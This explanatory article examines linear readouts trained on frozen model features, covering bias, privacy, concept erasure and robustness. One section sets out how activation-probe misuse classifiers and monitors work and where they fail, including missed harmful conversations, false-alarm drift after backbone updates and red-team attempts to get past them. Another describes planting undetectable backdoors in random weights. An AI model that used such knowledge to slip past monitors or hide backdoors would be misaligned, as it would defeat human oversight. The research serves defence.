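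The result is also limited because, as the last column shows, a trained model with fewer than 7 million weights beat the Gemma layers on all three tasks at length 30. Gemma had a clear advantage on associative recall, the task of retrieving the item paired with a given cue. Its error was about 0.05, while the error of a small transformer trained from scratch stayed above 0.4.

Random features can still be the better choice for smooth signals. On Mackey-Glass, a standard chaotic series, Bektursun measured an error of 0.122 for the Gemma layers and 0.051 for a random reservoir of the same width. A trained recurrent network had an error of 0.003.

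### Skills a readout cannot add

If a backbone gives two inputs the same features, every readout gives them the same output. Even if the features differ, a linear layer can't compute an answer that requires several further steps. Extra random neurons help with simple combinations such as ab, but the number needed for products of many unknown features grows as quickly as in the parity bound.

Bektursun found such limits even with trained input components. One task was matching nested brackets of two kinds, which requires keeping track of every open bracket. He tried five ways of reading information out of the Gemma layers and three layer counts, but the error never fell below 0.024, while a small trained transformer reached 0.0011. On Conway's Game of Life, where each cell depends on its neighbours in a grid, the best Gemma version got 21% of the cells wrong, compared with 5% for a trained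 recurrent network.

The output layer of a language model is already a linear readout, and fitting it to predict the next token of existing text is a convex problem. Ridge regression might even be practical for this. A model as wide as Gemma 4 31B has 5,376 features, so S would take up only about 230 megabytes, though G would have 1.3 billion entries for a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. But when the model generates long text, each new token becomes part of the next input, so the effect of an edit to the readout is no longer linear, as in a long reservoir forecast.

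The same feedback affects reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach language models multi-step skills. This method rewards a model for the outcomes of its own actions, and those actions determine which inputs it sees next. The objective is therefore generally not convex in the readout weights, even if the backbone stays frozen.

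## Experiments and deployed systems in which people inspect or correct a readout

Raising one weight in a linear readout by 0.5 adds half the corresponding feature's value to the output for every input, including inputs whose outputs the editor did not mean to change. It is also hard to tell which weight to edit in a large readout. ResNet-50's readout, for example, has 2,048 weights for each class, one per feature.

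### Readouts with few weights

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) replaced the last layer of trained networks with a readout in which most weights are exactly zero. A ridge penalty doesn't produce exact zeros. In the three-example readout, the ridge weight is 23/(14 + λ), which stays above zero for every λ. With a penalty of c|w|, the best weight is (46 − c)/28 until c reaches 46. From then on, the best weight is exactly 0, because any move away from zero raises the objective.

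Wong and colleagues used a mixture of the two penalties called the elastic net:

λ[(1 − α)½‖w‖² + α‖w‖₁]

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and α sets the mixture. The training problem is convex and, for α below 1, has a unique minimum. The solver fitted readouts on ImageNet for a range of penalty strengths within hours on one graphics processor.

Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%, although each class used 20 to 30 features. The largest weights also became a better guide to the predictions. With only the ten largest weights per class, the original readout was 58.5% accurate and the sparse one was 69.8% accurate. For film reviews, accuracy with only the five largest weights was 53.1% in the original readout, barely above guessing, and 90.4% in the sparse one.

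Wong and colleagues tested whether a sparse readout helps people by showing paid annotators pictures representing five of the features used for a class, along with the features' weights but not the name of the class. The annotators then guessed which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse readout and 36% with the original, while chance was 33%.

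In over 30% of the sparse readout's errors on ImageNet, setting one feature to zero for that image corrected the prediction. Annotators often recognised the cause, judging that the feature matched the misclassified image 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature. But each correction applies to only one image, and deleting the feature's weight from the readout would also change the score of every other image that activates the feature.

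The sparse readouts also exposed a correction that had gone wrong. Developers had retrained a toxic-comment detector because it treated the names of religious and ethnic groups as signs of toxicity. Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse readout to the retrained model and found that such names now counted as strong signs that a comment was harmless. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments changed the prediction to non-toxic 74% of the time with the sparse readout and 62% of the time with the retrained model's own readout, where the fault was much harder to find by inspecting the weights.

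### Readable weights and readable features

A short list of weights explains little if nobody knows what the features mean. The list can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a readout gives features a and b weights of 1 and 0. If the backbone instead supplied (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, weights of about 0.71 on each would give the same output for every input. Ridge regression makes identical predictions from either pair of features, but only the first pair gives a list with one nonzero weight.

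Wong and colleagues interpreted features partly through synthetic images that activate them strongly. These images are often hard to interpret for standard networks, so the paper's main examples come from a network trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input. With its original readout, that network scored 61.2% on ImageNet, 13 points below the standard network. Switching to a network with more readable features therefore reduced accuracy far more than limiting the readout to a short list of weights did.

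Researchers now also use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's features as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given input and each ideally corresponding to one recognisable pattern. A 2024 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes how one such feature revealed a flaw in classifiers for harmful requests. The feature responded to a formatting style that happened to accompany harmless requests in the synthetic training data, and the classifiers had learned to rely on it. One of these classifiers used the model's raw features, and its weights would have given an inspector little hint of the flaw.

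These readouts have been used commercially. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes one that detects personal data in the traffic of AI agents. Goodfire reports that the readout generalised from synthetic to real data much better than other kinds did. However, the readout's guarantees don't cover the autoencoder's training.

### Refitting the readout on balanced data

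A developer can also correct a readout without understanding its features, by refitting it on data in which a misleading cue no longer predicts the answer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a land bird on water or a water bird on land, so a network can classify most of them correctly from the background alone.

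They first checked whether the network had learned about the birds. Its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 74%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The backbone therefore supplied useful features of the bird, but the last layer gave too much weight to the background. They then refitted the last layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers of images from each combination, using a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (an L1 penalty).

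| Data set | Misleading cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

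The worst-group results are close to those of the best method that retrains the whole network. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the cue usually gives the right answer, so relying less on the cue lowers the averages.

Correcting a bias towards texture had a larger side effect. ImageNet classifiers tend to recognise objects by texture rather than shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on images without the original textures, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21% to 34%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76% to 65%. Training the whole network on the altered images resulted in 81% of decisions following shape and 60% accuracy on the ordinary photographs.

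Later papers reported that refitting helps even when the held-out data have the same imbalance as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that these gains come mainly from better balance. They varied the minority groups from 5% of the majority's size to equal size, in both the training and held-out data. Refitting clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and the result was close to that of training the whole network on equally balanced data. Two methods that had seemed to work without group labels also rebalanced the data indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples the first model got wrong.

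This revision fits the convex training problem, which implies that refitting on more data with the same cue will generally produce a readout that relies on that cue. The method's remaining advantage is that a developer has to balance only a small held-out set and can leave the original training data unchanged.

### Constraints on the weights

If developers know in advance how a readout should behave, they can include this requirement in the training problem. For example, a ridge readout with two features and λ = 1 might be trained on three examples: (1, 0) with target −2, (0, 1) with target 6, and (1, 1) with target 2. The best weights are (−1, 3). If the first feature is a loan applicant's savings, developers may want to rule out a negative weight on it.

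Requiring the first weight to be at least zero leaves half the plane of possible weights. The straight line between any two points in that half stays inside it, so every local minimum is still a global one, and the ridge penalty still makes it unique. The best allowed weights are (0, 2.67). Changing −1 to 0 by hand would give (0, 3), which has a slightly higher training objective because the second weight hasn't been refitted.

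The constraint guarantees monotonicity, meaning that more savings never lower the score if the other feature stays the same. With a deep backbone, the guarantee applies only to the features the backbone produces. It extends to an original input only if those features move in the right direction as that input increases, which is hard to ensure in a network trained end to end.

A fairness rule might require two groups to have the same average score. Each average is linear in the weights, so the rule is a linear equation and the problem stays convex. If a is the difference between the groups' average features, W the original ridge solution and A = S + λI, the best weights are

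w = W − A⁻¹a (aᵀW) / (aᵀA⁻¹a)

Suppose one group averages 1 higher than another on both features, so the original readout scores it 2 points higher on average. Requiring the groups' average scores to be equal changes the weights to (−2, 2), which lowers the prediction for the input (1, 1) from 2 to 0. The developer can calculate every such change before releasing the readout.

Two groups can have the same average score but different acceptance rates. If one group scores 0, 0, 0 and 4 and the other scores 1, 1, 1 and 1, both average 1, but only one person in the first group is above a threshold of 0.5, compared with all four in the second. A rule that equalises acceptance rates is generally not convex, because the number of people above a threshold changes in jumps as the weights change.

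Constraints also change what the auditor has to check. At the weights (0, 2.67), the gradient is zero for the second weight but not for the first, because making the first weight negative would lower the objective. The auditor has to confirm that only the declared constraint prevents further improvement.

### Removing a concept from the features

Instead of constraining one readout, a developer can edit the features so that no readout trained on them can predict a given concept, such as gender. *LEACE* (2023) derives a formula for the smallest edit that removes all covariance between the features and the concept. The simplest version uses the concept's label z for each input:

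x′ = x − Σ_xz Σ_zz⁺ (z − E[z])

Here Σ_xz is the covariance between the features and the label, Σ_zz is the label's variance, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. For example, suppose a feature has values 1 and 3 in one group and 5 and 7 in another of equal size. The formula adds 2 to each value in the first group and subtracts 2 from each value in the second, so both groups then have values 3 and 5.

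The label is often unavailable when a system is in use, so the standard version applies the same linear map and shift to every input. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that, for a concept with two groups, this removes at most one direction from the features after they are rescaled to equal variance in every direction. In the one-feature example, it would remove the feature entirely.

The guarantee for linear readouts holds because both groups have the same average features after the edit, so any linear readout gives them the same average score. With a convex loss, replacing each group's scores with their average never increases the loss. A linear readout trained to predict the concept therefore can't achieve a lower loss than a constant. In ridge regression on centred data, G becomes zero, so the weights do too.

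But the edit can leave information about the group behind. Suppose an edited feature has the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 in one group of four people and is always 0 in another. Both averages are zero, so a ridge readout trained to predict the group would ignore the feature. Yet a threshold of 0.5 puts seven of the eight people in the correct group. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers convex losses and the number of correct classifications isn't one. A non-linear layer with two ReLU neurons can separate the groups perfectly by computing the feature's absolute value. The guarantee is therefore much stronger when the edit comes directly before the readout than when further layers follow it.

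*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes equality overall from equality among people with the same true label. Suppose a feature averages 1 point higher for women than for men among qualified applicants, and 1 point lower among unqualified ones. If half of each gender is qualified, the overall averages match and LEACE makes no change, even though the feature's average still differs between equally qualified men and women.

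The edit can also harm performance on the intended task if the concept and the correct answer depend on the same features. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes SPLINCE, a variant that also keeps the covariance between the features and the task label unchanged. Both methods estimate their edits from data, so deleting a training example means updating the edit as well as the readout. For LEACE, this update can be exact because the covariances come from sums over examples, as S and G do.

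### Misuse detection in large language models

Several AI companies detect misuse by running a small classifier on a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token. Reusing these numbers takes little extra computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear readout on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

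A system for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a linear readout to screen every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier, a fine-tuned language model. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the readout escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second classifier cleared more than 99% of the escalated exchanges. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier system that ran a language model on every exchange. Testers found one serious vulnerability in around 198,000 attempts to get past it. When used alone, the readout flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did, which is one reason to use it for screening rather than for final decisions.

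At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested classifiers that detect cyber misuse (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They trained the classifiers below on short inputs and tested them on both short inputs and other kinds, including inputs of up to about a million tokens. The first classifier averages a linear score over all tokens, and the second takes the highest value of a moving average. The third, which they selected for further tests, adds non-linear layers and learned attention. The last column shows Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model.

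| Error | Linear, average | Linear, highest moving average | Non-linear with attention | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests flagged | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long harmless inputs flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short harmful requests missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in long inputs missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
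| Harmful conversations missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Averaging dilutes the evidence in a long input, while taking the highest value gives harmless inputs more chances to trigger a false alarm. The non-linear classifier reduces both problems and uses less than a ten-thousandth of the language model's computation. Referring the 8% least certain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower overall error than using either alone, although the uncertainty was large.

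The non-linear classifier's training problem is not convex. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation loss, so an exact deletion would require repeating that search.

Anthropic's readout is linear, but its training problem isn't convex. The loss gives more weight to tokens that already have high scores, so that the readout isn't penalized for giving low scores to the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange. For a harmful exchange of two tokens with scores w and 0, the loss is 0.80 at w = −3, 0.88 at −1.5, 0.69 at 0 and 0.08 at 3. Gradient descent that starts to the left of the peak near −1.5 moves away from the good solutions. Anyone can still calculate how a change in a weight affects a token's score, but the guarantees of a single minimum and exact influence no longer hold. Giving every token equal weight would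 make the problem convex, but Cunningham and colleagues found that it made the readout miss more attacks.

Other companies have moved further from linear readouts. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent classifier at Reflection AI with about 350,000 weights, and lists OpenAI's classifier as non-linear too. With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, Reflection AI's classifier detected 93.1% of harmful passages in recorded agent sessions, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3. Running the classifier on a separate graphics processor reduced the main model's output speed by 0.6%.

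### Changes to the backbone

All these classifiers depend on the features staying the same. Small numerical differences between computers appear to do little harm. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 classifiers and found that, for a fixed input, they still worked when the batch size and numerical precision changed. Updating the language model is riskier.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set linear readouts to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the underlying models. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of 18 tests, which covered 16 public updates, and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

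The readouts still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a test of ranking alone would have missed the problem. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, raising them all by 1.3 standard deviations increases the share above the threshold from 1% to 15%. If the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. A certificate that the readout's weights are optimal for the old features wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it would remain valid.

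Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts, without new labels, brought the rate back to its target in all nine tests in the first phase of the study. But the deployer has to know that the backbone has changed.

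## What the frozen backbone still carries

The formula for a ridge readout takes the backbone's features, φ, as given, so its guarantees hold for whatever φ the developer supplies. A certificate that the readout's weights are optimal would be just as valid if the backbone had memorised private records or learned a prejudice. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that deleting data from the readout "is not sufficient" if the backbone also learned from them. Their tweet experiment could have this problem because its backbone had already learned from Twitter posts. If a post were in the training data for both the backbone and the readout, a deletion request would remove it only from the readout.

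In the three-example readout, a deleted example can still affect predictions through the frozen backbone. Suppose a developer first trains a one-weight backbone, φ(x) = θx, on all three examples with the usual penalty, which gives θ = 1.533. The developer then freezes the backbone and fits a readout on its features. When someone asks to delete (3, 6), the developer subtracts its contribution from S and G. The new readout is exactly the one that the other two examples would give on these features, and its prediction for the input 4 is 3.69. If the backbone had also been trained without (3, 6), θ would have been 0.833 and the prediction 3.11. The deleted example therefore still raises the prediction by 0.58, and no check of the readout would reveal this.

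*Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (Nahass, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about an earlier method that changes only the last layer. The paper's method gives each unwanted image the label of a nearby wrong class, then fine-tunes the network. Success means that the network misclassifies those images. This is a different goal from matching a model retrained without them, because a network that never saw a particular photograph of a cat will usually still recognise the cat. For a large pretrained backbone, exact deletion still requires repeating some or all of the training.

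The backbone may also contain most of the system's ability. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) points out that the vision-language model CLIP labels 96.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without training on any of them. Training a readout on that data set could raise accuracy by only a few percentage points, and exact deletion applies only to what the readout adds.

### Personal data in pretrained weights

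GPT-2, an early language model, can complete the phrase "The phone number of Peter W. is:" with a real man's number, along with his fax number and addresses. Tramèr and colleagues explain that he had put his contact details in a report to the government several years earlier. The coding assistant Copilot reportedly memorised the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet after the owner uploaded the key by mistake, and another user withdrew the money.

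Larger models memorise too. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 verbatim training passages from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights anyone can download, had memorised a few books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel.

A readout may hide this memorised text without removing it. A classifier that returns only two scores can't output a phone number, so its ordinary users are unlikely to extract one. But anyone who has the backbone's weights can put the original output layer back and query the language model directly. This includes the staff of the organisation that deployed the classifier, and everyone else if the weights are public.

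Tramèr and colleagues are mainly concerned with what developers tell the public about differential privacy. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small failure probability. Developers often pretrain a model on web data without this protection and then fine-tune it on sensitive data with it. The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, and the pretraining data get "absolutely no privacy". In the paper's example, a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with a very strict ε of 0.1 and advertises the model as private. Peter W. tries the model and sees his own phone number. The company's only defence is that its promise did not cover his data.

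One objection is that publishing the number caused the harm, not training on it. Tramèr and colleagues reply that a model can spread information far beyond where it was posted. They compare this to doxing, which gathers scattered public details about a person and puts them where everyone can find them. They also doubt that educating the public would solve the problem, since people already find differential privacy hard to understand without two classes of data.

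The same criticism applies to exact unlearning. A company could truthfully announce that it had deleted a customer's records exactly, with a certificate to prove it, while the backbone could still reproduce the customer's address, learned from a web page. An honest announcement would have to specify which readout and data set the deletion covers.

### European law on unlawfully trained models

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reproduce them. A model trained on personal data therefore counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract the data from the weights, and that queries could reveal them, deliberately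 or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the model. Limiting the readout to two scores would therefore not be enough to make the backbone anonymous.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can impose a fine or order the developer to erase part of the data. Where that isn't possible, and if the measure is proportionate, they can order the developer to erase the whole data set or the model itself. Erasing the model would also disable every readout that depends on it. S and G contain sums over the old backbone's features, which can't be converted into sums over a new one's. An organisation that kept these sums but discarded its records would have no data to fit a replacement readout.

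Most organisations with a frozen backbone got it from someone else. If it still contains unlawfully processed personal data, the EDPB expects regulators to ask whether the organisation checked where the training data came from and whether an authority or court had already found an infringement. High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act come with a declaration that they comply with data protection law, but regulators need not treat it as conclusive. If the developer can demonstrate that the model is anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use.

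These are general principles for case-by-case decisions, and the EDPB is still developing them. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted for public consultation in July, explain that the same information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. By that reasoning, a set of weights might be personal data for the company that still has the training text, but not for a hospital that has no realistic way to identify anyone from them. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from the same day, confirm that EU data protection law applies when a company scrapes personal data from the web, even if the data is publicly available.

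### Bias that survives refitting

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) planted a fault in a backbone to test whether a readout would inherit it. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, where dogs make up 118 of the 1,000 classes, and trained an image network on the altered data set. They then froze the network's weights and trained a new last layer on other data sets, ranging from 2,040 photographs of flowers to 75,750 of food. None of the new training images contained the square.

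On test images with the square, these readouts made more mistakes than readouts on a clean backbone. The fault transferred even when only a small fraction of the ImageNet images had the square, and raising that fraction didn't consistently make it worse. Fine-tuning the whole network on the new data reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

Next, they put the square on new training images at random, so that it no longer predicted any class. Fine-tuning the whole network on these images removed the fault, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it.

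A one-feature backbone shows why this can happen. Let a be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, let t be 1 when the square is present and 0 otherwise, and suppose the backbone outputs a + 2t. On images without squares, the best readout gives this feature a weight of 1. Adding a square to a cat image then raises its score from −1 to +1, so the readout classifies it as a dog. If half the training images of each animal have squares, least squares halves the weight and sets the constant to −0.5. Adding a square still raises any image's score by 1. A dog without a square and a cat with one now both score 0, because the backbone gives them the same feature value. If the backbone also supplied t as a separate feature, the readout could subtract 2t and recover a exactly. Fine-tuning the whole network can instead remove t from the original feature.

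Refitting the last layer worked for Kirichenko and colleagues partly because their backbone supplied features of the bird as well as the background.

Salman and colleagues found the same pattern with a social bias. They pretrained networks to classify faces as young or old, using either a balanced data set or one with mostly young women and old men. They then trained new last layers on three other sets of faces, each with as many young people as old within each gender it included.

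| Training data | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased backbone | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Balanced backbone | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Last layer, women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Last layer, 80% women | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Last layer, half women | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

With all the sets, predictions depended more on gender when the backbone was biased than when it was balanced. An auditor who inspected only the last layer's training data would have found no link between gender and age in any of the three sets.

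The problem also occurs without deliberate manipulation. Ordinary ImageNet networks associate a chain-like pattern with the class "chainlink fence". When Salman and colleagues overlaid such a pattern on CIFAR-10 images, a last layer trained on ImageNet features predicted one class far more often, although CIFAR-10 has no fence class. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 was unaffected.

In these experiments, the researchers froze the backbone's weights but let the running averages that normalise each layer's activity keep updating. The features therefore depended slightly on the new data, so subtracting an example from a ridge readout's sums would not have deleted it exactly. A developer who wants exact deletion has to freeze these averages as well.

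In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) also found that fine-tuned models can inherit biases from misleading correlations and from the underrepresentation of a group. But fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data corrected these biases, often with almost no loss of performance. The yellow-square experiment suggests that such changes may work less well when only the readout can adapt.

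### Small changes to the input

A classifier can also give different answers to two inputs that look the same to a person. For a readout with weights w, a change in the input from x to x′ changes the score by w·(φ(x′) − φ(x)). This is at most the length of w times the distance between the two feature vectors. If the backbone never magnifies a change by more than a factor of L, then

change in score ≤ ‖w‖ × L × ‖x′ − x‖

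With a readout norm of 2, a backbone sensitivity of 50 and an input change of 0.01, the bound on the change in score is 1.0. If the decision threshold is zero, an input with a score of 0.8 could cross it. An input with a score of 1.2 would stay above it under any change of that size.

Convex training gives the developer some control over the first factor. The minimum of the ridge objective can't exceed its value at zero weights, so λ‖W‖² is at most the sum of the squared targets, and a larger λ forces the weights to shrink. But smaller weights also lower the scores. Halving every weight in the example would reduce the bound to 0.5 and the score from 0.8 to 0.4, so the input would be no safer. For more protection, the developer needs features that differ much more between classes than they do under small input changes, and this depends mostly on the backbone.

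For images, the bound quickly becomes useless. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Changing every number by one brightness step (1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1) is invisible, but the total change has a length of 1.52. With the same readout and backbone, the bound on the change in score is then 152.

The true effect may be far smaller, but L is hard to calculate for a deep network. Multiplying the largest magnification of each layer gives a valid upper bound, but that bound is already 4,096 for 12 layers that each at most double a change. Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that the standard attention layer has no finite L unless its inputs are bounded. Developers can instead search for small changes that flip a decision. Finding one would prove that the system is vulnerable, but a failed search proves very little.

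Random features are simple enough for exact theory, and the theory gives reason to worry about robustness. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke showed that a model needs roughly as many parameters as there are numbers in the training data to fit noisy data both closely and smoothly. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, that is about 150 million. In 2023, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli proved that a readout on random features that fits its training data exactly remains sensitive to small input changes, however many features it has. They also studied a randomly initialised network linearised around its starting weights, which becomes robust once it is large enough if its activation function treats positive and negative inputs alike.

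Their theorem covers readouts that fit the training data exactly, so a strong ridge penalty might avoid the problem by accepting some training error. The developer could also train on the worst small change to each example. For a linear readout with a convex loss, this training is still convex, because the maximum of several convex functions is convex. But S and G no longer determine the solution, so the developer can no longer delete data exactly by subtraction. Hassani and Javanmard found in 2022 that, in random-feature models trained this way, using many more features than the data require can reduce robustness on new inputs.

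### Random weights and public randomness

A random backbone isn't trained on data, so it can't have memorized anyone's phone number or learned from pretraining images to associate men with old age. But it can still carry a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever draws the random features can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find.

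The remedy is to prevent the developer from controlling the random draw. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways: the auditor supplies the random numbers, the developer proves that it sampled them correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. A public source of randomness can also work. The developer first publishes the program that turns a seed into weights, with all its settings, and names a future public value as the seed, such as the result of a particular lottery draw. Once the value is known, anyone can run the program and compare its output with the developer's weights. A laptop can generate the weights of Köster and Uchida's largest plain reservoir in about a second, so no cryptographic proof is necessary.

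The order of these steps matters because a developer who can try 1,000 seeds in private can probably find a backbone with a property that only one draw in 1,000 would have by chance. Changing the size or scaling after seeing the seed gives similar freedom. Keeping to this order rules out some common practices, such as searching over several random reservoirs for the one that forecasts best, unless the developer publishes the seeds and the selection rule in advance. Public randomness only prevents tampering, so an honestly drawn backbone can still be highly sensitive to small input changes.

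Pretrained weights have no equivalent remedy. A public seed could fix their starting values and the order of the data, and a reproducible run such as OPEN-1B lets auditors replay the training. But the weights also depend on which data the developer collected, filtered and repeated, and a public random draw can't make those choices. If someone had added yellow squares to a few training images beforehand, an auditor could replay every step correctly and get the same faulty weights. Goldwasser and colleagues note that verified training works when a company supplies only computing power, but that the problem is considerably harder when it also supplies expertise. Organisations download pretrained backbones largely because they lack that expertise.

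### Trust and capability

The backbones that are easiest to verify are therefore the weakest. Anyone can regenerate a random backbone from a public seed, but in the experiments above, random features did poorly at language and at selecting information by content. The capable backbones were trained on huge collections of text or images, which reintroduces the opacity that training only a readout was meant to avoid.

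Figures from Tramèr and colleagues show how strong the incentive is. Without pretraining, the best differentially private model reached 39.4% accuracy on ImageNet, with a weak guarantee of ε = 8. Pretraining on 4 billion web images raised accuracy to 86.8% with a much stronger guarantee of ε = 1, though that guarantee covered only the ImageNet data. Several leading results of this kind used JFT, a collection of web images that researchers treated as public although Google has not released it. Outsiders can download the ImageNet data, which the researchers treated as private.

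Tramèr and colleagues note that the best pretrained models are too large to run on most people's devices, so users have to send their inputs to a company's servers. An auditor who can't run the backbone can't confirm that the readout learned from its features.

As a middle option, a developer could pretrain only on carefully chosen sources, or on data whose owners explicitly agreed to its use. Tramèr and colleagues call it an open question whether this would bring similar benefits. At the extreme, some researchers have pretrained on a single image of 600 × 225 pixels, which an auditor could examine by eye.

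Developers can also apply differential privacy to pretraining. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights that it trained this way from the start, and reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee only limits what the model can retain about any one passage of text, so a readout on the model's features could still inherit a bias that thousands of passages share.
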